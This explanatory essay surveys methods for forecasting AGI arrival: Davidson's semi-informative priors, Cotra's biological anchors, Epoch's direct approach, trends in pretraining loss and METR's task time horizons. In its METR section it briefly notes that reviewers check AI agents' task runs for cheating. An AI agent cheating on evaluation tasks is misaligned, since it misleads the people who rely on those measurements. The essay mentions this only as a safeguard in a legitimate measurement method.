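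m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

For p = 1/300, n = 70 and m = 10, this is 10/379, or 2.6 per cent. The last two columns of the table are conditional on AGI not having arrived by the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2026, as seen from 1956 | Chance in 2027 | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 59% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 41% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
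| 1/300 | 19% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 7% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Seventy years without AGI are strong evidence against Laplace's starting estimate of a 1/2 chance each year, and reduce it to 1/72. Someone who started at 1/1,000 expected those failures and learns little from them, so their estimate falls only to 1/1,070. The failures therefore count against very high estimates but do not justify very low ones. As Davidson argues, a forecaster who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next decade must have another reason, such as a belief that it was always going to take many centuries.

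For a fixed deadline, n + m stays the same as the years pass, so the probability falls by the same amount each year. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/379 (4.2 per cent) at the end of 2020. If AGI still hasn't arrived, the chance will be 10/379 at the end of 2026 and 1/379 at the end of 2035.

The general formula has one more setting, which controls how fast the forecaster learns. We can think of the prior as a record of imaginary trials, with b failures and one success. The setting changes the number of these "virtual successes". If that number is v, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(1/p + n/v). Suppose p is 1/100 and 100 trials have failed. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one, to 1/1,100. Davidson finds the last two updates unreasonable and prefers values between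 0.5 and 1. With p = 1/300, choosing 0.5 rather than 1 changes the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated in 2020, by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Four reference classes

The choice of p matters much more. Davidson used four reference classes to narrow it down.

| Reference class | Evidence or assumption | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
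| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Ten such projects, of which fewer than 0.5 should succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in all of history, with allowance for faster progress today | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures resolved each year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

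Estimating p from the first class takes a lot of judgement. With one virtual success, the median wait is 1/p − 1 trials, so a median of 75 years would suggest a p of 1/76. But the list contains only projects that succeeded, and AGI may be harder than most of them. Davidson's conservative estimate of 1/300 allows for this and gives a 25 per cent chance of success in the first 100 years.

The second class is a check on the method. If applying the same reasoning to every ambitious technology implied that several would transform the world each decade, p would have to be lower.

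Davidson settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300 or perhaps higher. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The chance of AGI within ten years varies six-fold between 1/1,000 and 1/100, so uncertainty about this input makes the formula's output imprecise.

### Counting effort instead of years

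A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tries defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total number of researcher-years so far.

This definition comes from a standard economic model of research,

dA/dt = δLA^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects the productivity of research. If φ is below 1, as the history of research suggests, A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is total researcher-years. Each 1 per cent increase in R then raises A by the same percentage. If each such improvement has an equal chance of producing AGI, so does each 1 per cent increase in R.

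Davidson sets the first-trial probability by assuming that the earlier estimate of 1/300 a year was right for a typical field. The research workforce in the United States grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers suggests growth of about 11 per cent a year in AI. At these rates, a year of AI research counts as two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 count as 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 per cent, instead of 4.2 per cent. The chance rises by a factor of less than two and a half because the years without AGI also count as more failed trials.

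The size of the AI workforce is uncertain. Other sources, including conference attendance, put its growth at 3 to 21 per cent a year, which gives a 3 to 11 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To convert this into ordinary years, Davidson compares progress in algorithms with growth in research. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold, or five and a half halvings, while the total researcher-years spent on AI roughly doubled. Davidson concludes that one doubling of researcher-years is worth about five doublings of computation. Researcher-years take 16 years to double in an ordinary field, so each doubling of computation is worth about 3.3 ordinary years.

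Davidson measured the growth in computation from what $1 would buy in 1956 to what was used to train GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about $4.6 million. Computation also became 10¹¹ times cheaper over that period, so the total increase was about 59 doublings, or 193 ordinary years. He expected the price to fall another 100-fold by 2036 and considered two budgets for the largest training run. A budget of $100 million implies 11 more doublings and a 7 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, while $100 billion implies 21 more doublings and a 12 per cent chance. Other versions, which use estimates of how much computation brains and evolution needed, gave higher figures, and his average for computation was 15 per cent.

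### Mixing the versions

Davidson gives each version of the model an initial weight and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A version that assigned a high probability to AGI arriving early loses weight when it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The chances of 64 failures are then 12, 61 and 94 per cent, respectively. By the end of 2020, after those failures, the weights have become 7, 36 and 56 per cent. With these weights, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if the weights had stayed equal.

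Keeping the weights fixed would be incoherent as well as too optimistic. Davidson gives the example of a button that either has a 50 per cent chance of making a sound each time someone presses it, or never makes one. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the first press has a 25 per cent chance of making a sound. Someone who never updated the weights would also give the second and third presses a 25 per cent chance, and so give a 58 per cent chance of at least one sound in three presses. That is higher than the 50 per cent chance that the button can make a sound at all.

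In one of the versions, AGI is impossible. The formula leaves out this possibility, since the probability it gives for AGI approaches 100 per cent as m grows. If the initial weight on impossibility is 20 per cent and p is 1/300, the weight rises to 23 per cent by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.2 per cent instead of 4.2 per cent. With p = 1/10, the weight on impossibility rises to 67 per cent, because if AGI were that easy, someone should have built it already. The chance by 2036 is then 5.9 per cent, less than the 7.9 per cent for p = 1/50.

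| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of the count | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
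| Chance of AGI by 2100, as seen from 2020 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high columns each combine several assumptions that push in the same direction, so Davidson regards them as quite extreme. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) reports that the central version reaches a 10 per cent probability of AGI in about 2044 and 50 per cent only after 2100.

### Are there really trials?

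AI research is not a series of yearly lottery draws. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* at LessWrong argued that there is no clear "first trial", let alone a sensible probability for it, and called the resulting prior "useless".

Davidson replies that the model doesn't need trials. The formula also describes a direct belief about how long AGI takes, with a chance of n/(1/p − 1 + n) that it takes at most n years. Choosing p = 1/300 means believing that the median is 299 years and that much longer waits are quite possible. This answers the objection to the word "trial", but the 299 years is still a guess.

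The starting date is also debatable. One could start in 2000, roughly when a computer as powerful as the brain became affordable (for $1 billion), or in 5000 BCE, since people have always tried to automate their work. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated in 2020, is 4.8 per cent with a 2000 start and 0.2 per cent with a 5000 BCE start. But starting in 5000 BCE counts a year in ancient Egypt the same as a year of modern research. If we weight each year by economic growth, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 220 modern years, and the chance is 2.7 per cent. The starting date matters more when p is high, because each year without AGI then lowers the estimate more. With p = 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from 9 to 12 per cent.

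A more serious problem is that the formula makes success most likely in the first year of research. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that technology improves, so the chance of success each year should rise over time. Davidson tested this with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25 per cent, so lowering the chance in the early years raised it in later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and to 6.9 per cent with a hundred.

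The rise is modest because the model doesn't specify how many of the achievements are still missing, and there might be only one. Knowing the number would change the answer a great deal. If three independent achievements were still missing at the end of 2020, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, the chance of all three arriving by then would be 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

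The formula also works poorly when a forecaster believes that AGI will probably arrive by some particular point. Suppose a forecaster counts each factor of ten in computation as a trial, and is 90 per cent sure that AGI will take no more than 20 further factors of ten. Then b has to be 2.2, which puts half of the probability in the first 2.2 factors of ten, and the forecaster may not have intended that. In such cases Davidson recommends a different distribution, such as one that spreads the probability evenly over the factors of ten.

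### Adding what the prior leaves out

The person in isolation has never seen an AI system. Davidson left out evidence from such systems so that people could agree on a starting point before they argued about how close AI was to human ability. He acknowledged that the model's near-term probabilities were too high for 2020, when AI was plainly not about to match people at every cognitive task. Ruling out AGI by 2025 lowered his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8 to 4.6 per cent, partly because only 11 of the 16 years would then remain.

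Evidence about AI itself can raise the estimate much more. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress had doubled in speed by late 2026 would be new information to someone who knew only about inputs. To update on such evidence, we divide its probability if AGI arrives by 2036 by its probability if AGI doesn't, then multiply the prior odds by this ratio. If everything we know about current AI is 20 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, a prior of 5 per cent becomes 51 per cent. A prior of 1 per cent becomes 17 per cent, so the prior still matters, but forecasters would do better to spend their time estimating the ratio.

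Davidson says a prior of this kind is not worth forming when much better evidence is available, such as when Apple has already announced the release date of the next iPhone. He also expects such a prior to matter less when people can measure how much progress they have made towards a goal and how fast they are moving. His later work includes a simulation of AI speeding up AI research, which tries to model that progress directly.

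Updating the prior can count the same evidence twice. The computation version already includes the growth of training runs that Davidson expected by 2036, so only growth faster or slower than he expected is new evidence. Faster growth means that more trials are still to come, but also that more have already failed.

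## Estimates of the computing power AGI would need

Davidson's prior can count growth in computation as evidence without specifying how much computation AGI would take. Other forecasters estimate the amount. They put a probability distribution on R, the computation needed to build AGI, and project C(t), the most that any project will be able to afford in year t. The timeline is then

F(t) = P(R ≤ C(t))

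The Uncertain Future treated hardware for brain-like AI in much the same way, but its users had to supply the distribution for R themselves.

### Early dates based on the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the first such forecasts in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to match this by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the brain's computing power by around 2020, and human-level AI to follow in 2029, once researchers had the software. In 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a full probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI. It was lognormal, with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war happened first.

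By 2010, $10 million bought far more than 10¹³ operations per second, but no program came close to human ability. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. In machine learning, developers also have to train the program, which takes vastly more computation than running it for a second.

### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecasts the arrival of a "transformative model" by estimating the computation needed to train it. Such a model is a single trained AI whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra measures computation in FLOP (arithmetic operations). She first estimates how many FLOP the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, then allows for later improvements in algorithms. For comparison, training GPT-3 in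 2020 took roughly 10²³ FLOP.

Three of Cotra's six estimates, or anchors, assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than the brain. For these,

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and allows the model ten times as much, so F is 10¹⁶. P is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable numbers. Extrapolating from existing networks gives an estimate of about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. K·P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, which grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters.

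H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that has to learn a new profession in each training example might get it only after months of subjective time.

Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, which suggests a long horizon. But developers might shorten it by having models imitate experts, by rewarding behaviour that people expect to work out well, or by dividing long tasks into short steps. She therefore used three ranges for H, each spanning a factor of a thousand.

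For the middle range, a typical H is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. In a worked example elsewhere in the report, Cotra sets K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, which would imply 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples here. The total is then

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's own median, calculated from full distributions for all the inputs, is 3 × 10³⁴.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
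|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with H of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
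| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems already needed far more experience than a person. GPT-3, for example, trained on text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²¹ animals alive at any time and 10⁴ FLOP per second for each animal, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. She used 10⁴ because the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm.

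The genome has about 750 million bytes, so an AI with that many parameters would need far fewer training examples. Cotra tested the idea on a smaller problem, learning a new video game as fast as a person does. She estimated that training an ordinary network to do this would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so unsurprisingly nobody had done it. If the genome set the number of parameters, the cost would have been two or three million dollars, and someone should have succeeded already.

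Cotra used a similar argument to lower the probability that transformative AI would need relatively little computing power. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. If that much were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. She set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero and made progressively smaller reductions between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10 per cent of the short-horizon anchor's.

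### When the computation becomes affordable

Cotra projected three trends to estimate C(t). According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a million-fold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years until they reached a limit that varied by anchor.

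We can use these inputs to find when the medium-horizon median becomes affordable. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so it should buy 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. A $1 billion training run in 2025 would then use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, they will be four times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020, so the run would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 7.3 orders of magnitude more.

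After 2025, the three trends add 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the remaining 7.3 orders of magnitude take nearly 19 years, so the crossing comes in late 2043. By then the training run would cost more than $600 billion, above the spending limit. If American GDP grows by 3 per cent a year from $21 trillion in 2020, the limit delays the crossing to 2044. The same arithmetic gives about 2035 for the short-horizon median and 2058 for the long-horizon one. These dates ignore Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, which would push the later ones back.

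To combine the anchors, Cotra took the probability under each one that the required computation would be affordable by a given year, multiplied it by the anchor's weight and added up the results. For example, if the medium-horizon anchor's median requirement becomes affordable in 2044, that anchor contributes half of its 30 per cent weight, or 15 percentage points, to the total for that year. The last row of the table contributes nothing, because she assumed that a requirement above the evolution anchor would rule out transformative AI this century.

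The model gave an 8 per cent chance by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for arrival by early dates, because regulation or other unforeseen obstacles might slow development, and too low for arrival by late ones, because researchers would have time to find other routes.

### Cotra's revisions

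In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought transformative AI required less capability. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI could quickly develop the remaining capabilities. If ten years of human work remained and automation made research ten times as fast, the work would take one year.

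This also made shorter horizons more plausible, because programming offers quick feedback and a model might speed up AI research even if it learned unfamiliar skills less efficiently than a person. Cotra also added an anchor for larger versions of the GPT models.

One of her updates instead delayed the forecast. In 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Cotra had set the size of her hypothetical AI model by comparison with the brain, so using more data per parameter raised her estimate of the computation needed. Critics found it strange that a method needing less computation to reach a given performance should delay the forecast, since developers could still use the old method. The delay makes sense only if the brain's size is a better guide to what AI needs than the performance of actual models, which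 seems doubtful.

### The direct approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI avoided the brain altogether in 2023. Their "direct approach" starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts how well a language model will predict text. The Chinchilla study used

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average surprise per token, which is lower when the model predicts better. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people's writing is partly unpredictable.

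The excess loss, L − E, is the average evidence per token that a text came from the model and not from a person. A judge who starts at even odds needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence to become 90 per cent confident. An ideal judge therefore needs about 2.2/(L − E) tokens, and human judges need more because they are less perceptive.

The forecaster next chooses a length of text, such as that of a scientific paper. If experts cannot tell the model's papers from a scientist's, the argument goes, the model can probably do the intellectual work of writing them. The scaling law then gives the computation needed to reach that point. Barnett and Besiroglu treated this as a rough upper limit, because an AI could do useful science without writing exactly like a person. The default version of their model combined this estimate with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, and gave a median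 of around 2033.

The computing power required is extremely sensitive to the inputs. With the Chinchilla constants, using 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model leaves an excess loss of 0.24, so an ideal judge could recognise its writing after about nine tokens. If the goal is a 10,000-token paper and human judges need 50 times as much text as an ideal judge to recognise the model's writing, the excess loss has to fall to 2.2 × 50 / 10,000, or 0.011, which takes about 3 × 10³² FLOP. If they need only five times as much, the requirement rises to 10³⁹ FLOP.

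Estimating E is just as difficult. The Chinchilla study put it at 1.69, but Besiroglu and others refitted the same data in 2024 and got 1.82. The difference is about 12 times the 0.011 in the example. With the refitted constants, the requirement falls from 3 × 10³² to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The direct approach is weakest where it infers a model's abilities from the text it produces. A model might write a convincing paper with invented results, and readers might not notice. It might also do excellent research long before its prose became indistinguishable from a person's. The approach needs a prediction of which abilities will appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published the losses of its own models in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had made such a prediction.

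### Does the brain tell us anything?

Yudkowsky rejected biological anchors in 2021. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant before anyone could afford the enormous training runs in Cotra's report.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report does not make, such as that developers will build transformative AI in the way it describes or that its estimates of computation determine when it will arrive. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on AI timelines.

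This is a good defence of the report as a rough upper limit on the computing power needed. If a training run as large as the long-horizon anchor would probably work, then so would any method researchers discover that needs less computing power. But an upper limit can only support the claim that AI should arrive by some date, and gives no reason to treat 2050 as the median.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) points out that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, and that AI has improved largely through more computation and more efficient training. This supports using computation to forecast AGI, though it doesn't show that the brain is the right basis for estimating how much AGI needs. In the one comparison Cotra offered, her framework implied that the AI of 2020 should be much less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee. She found this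 consistent with what she saw, but it is hard to imagine a result that would clearly have contradicted it.

### Wide anchors and chosen weights

Cotra's medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range of 13 orders of magnitude, but exponential growth turns large factors into moderate delays. The short- and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of ten million, which comes to 23 years in the calculation above. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* adds that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the median but makes the distribution much narrower, so the other anchors matter for estimating the chance of a very early or very late date.

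Cotra says the weights are personal judgments. She gives an 80 per cent chance that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough, but can imagine someone defending a figure of one third. She gives "none of these" a weight of 10 per cent, but thinks 25 per cent would also be reasonable. If we use 25 per cent and shrink the other weights in proportion, the chance by 2050 falls from 47 to 39 per cent and the chance by 2100 from 78 to 65 per cent.

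Cotra published her spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own weights. This makes it easier to find where people disagree, but it doesn't establish whose weights are right. When Epoch AI asked its staff to divide their trust among five models of AI timelines, they gave Cotra's biological anchors report half of the total on average, compared with 28 per cent for Davidson's prior.

Two other objections to Cotra's model turned out to be important. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that Cotra used single values for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve, so her distribution left out much of the parameter uncertainty and was probably too narrow. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that such a complicated model could depend on one or two growth rates, and that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single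 paper about image recognition.

### The projections against the record

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. In the image-recognition study that she and Davidson used, the computation needed for a given result halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative task.

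| Input | Cotra's yearly growth after 2025 | More recent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold since 2020 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold, implied by the rows above and below |
| Training computation | 1.9-fold | 5-fold since 2020 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | about 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | about 15-fold |

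The recent figures for spending and training computation come from Epoch AI, which expects these trends to continue until 2030. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, because she expected spending to grow much faster before 2025 than afterwards. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses slightly different estimates, putting expected growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year and actual growth at 10.7-fold. It finds that Cotra came fairly close on spending and hardware prices, and that most of the error came from her forecast of algorithmic progress.

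If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020, they were 243 times as efficient by 2025, rather than four times. The same $1 billion training run was then equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon median requirement stays the same, but if we keep Cotra's other projections, it becomes affordable in about 2032 instead of 2044. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it becomes affordable in about 2030.

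Algorithmic progress is still poorly measured. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about 3- to 4-fold a year. One of them comes from *The Price of Progress*, which divides the fall in the price of running open models by the fall in hardware prices, so it measures the cost of using AI rather than training it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training computation any model has used to reach a given capability, and finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year. These gains apply to capabilities that some model already has, and reaching a capability for the first time could be much harder.

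Small experiments suggest slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with each year's public methods and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it 44 times as efficient, a gain of slightly less than 2-fold a year.

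The gap may arise because many improvements help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that raises efficiency by 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold at 10²⁵. If real methods behave like this, no single number describes algorithmic progress, and effective compute becomes a less reliable measure because it treats algorithms and computation as separate factors that multiply. A slowdown in spending would then also slow measured algorithmic progress.

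### A break in the trend

OpenAI's November 2026 data covered the pretraining loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022. This is a model's loss before any further training to follow instructions or solve problems, and OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

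Under a scaling law like Chinchilla's, if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the excess loss shrinks by a constant percentage, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute must have grown much faster than before, unless the measurements are misleading. Mowshowitz reports two reasons they might be: OpenAI's test sample is small, and the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

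If a forecaster wants to know when the loss will fall by another 0.3, the old rate gives nearly 14 years and the new rate gives less than two. The average rate over the whole period, about three and a half years at the old rate and nine months at the new one, is 0.046 a year, which gives six and a half years. All three forecasts use the same data. The random-walk model of technology costs would use the average and treat the recent fall as a lucky shock.

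Which rate to extrapolate depends on why the trend broke. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, the recent rate mostly reflects catching up, and the average over the whole period is the best guide to the future. If AI is now speeding up research, the recent rate could continue or increase. The two explanations fit the data so far about equally well, but they predict very different losses for the models of 2027.

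Statistical tests can help a forecaster choose between curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and checks how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. A test like this is unlikely to detect a change in trend when only a few months of data follow it.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes AI useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models improved greatly.

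## Trends in measured AI ability

Forecasters can also test what AI systems can do and extrapolate the results. Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate because they stop at 100 per cent, and a rise from 40 to 50 per cent may not be the same improvement as a rise from 80 to 90. METR instead measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

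### Measuring a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with clear, checkable results. It hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete them as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

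According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the length of the task, p is the AI's chance of success, and α and β are constants for that AI. When p is 50 per cent, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 4, β is 0.5 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁸ minutes, or a little over four hours. The AI then has a 73 per cent chance of completing a task a quarter as long and a 27 per cent chance of completing one four times as long. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

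METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the leading models. The slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not force the points onto a line.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, calculated confidence intervals by resampling. They randomly drew groups of similar tasks, tasks within those groups and runs of each task, allowing repeats, then refitted the curves. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the AI's attempts, but not for errors in the human times, the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape, or any difference between these tasks and ordinary work.

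In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks, which widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14 per cent. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

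ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they should, which changes the slope of the trend. Suppose typical professionals would need twice as long as METR's testers on ten-hour tasks, but the same time on one-minute tasks. A measured rise from a one-minute horizon to a ten-hour one would then really be a rise to twenty hours. That is 10.2 doublings instead of 9.2, so the true doubling time would be about 10 per cent shorter than the measured one.

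### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, possibly faster in 2024. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It did not retest the oldest models. When it combined the oldest models' earlier results with the new ones, the doubling time was still 196 days, although the points fitted a straight line slightly less well.

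The pace changed during the period this long-run average covers. ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave separate doubling times for 2024 and 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and later estimates were shorter still.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average (ryan_greenblatt) | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 (ryan_greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
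| 2025, up to August (ryan_greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already estimated growth at about 10-fold a year and attributed this to companies rapidly shifting computation into reinforcement learning. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because spending on reinforcement learning could not keep growing so much faster than total spending once it was a sizable share of the total.

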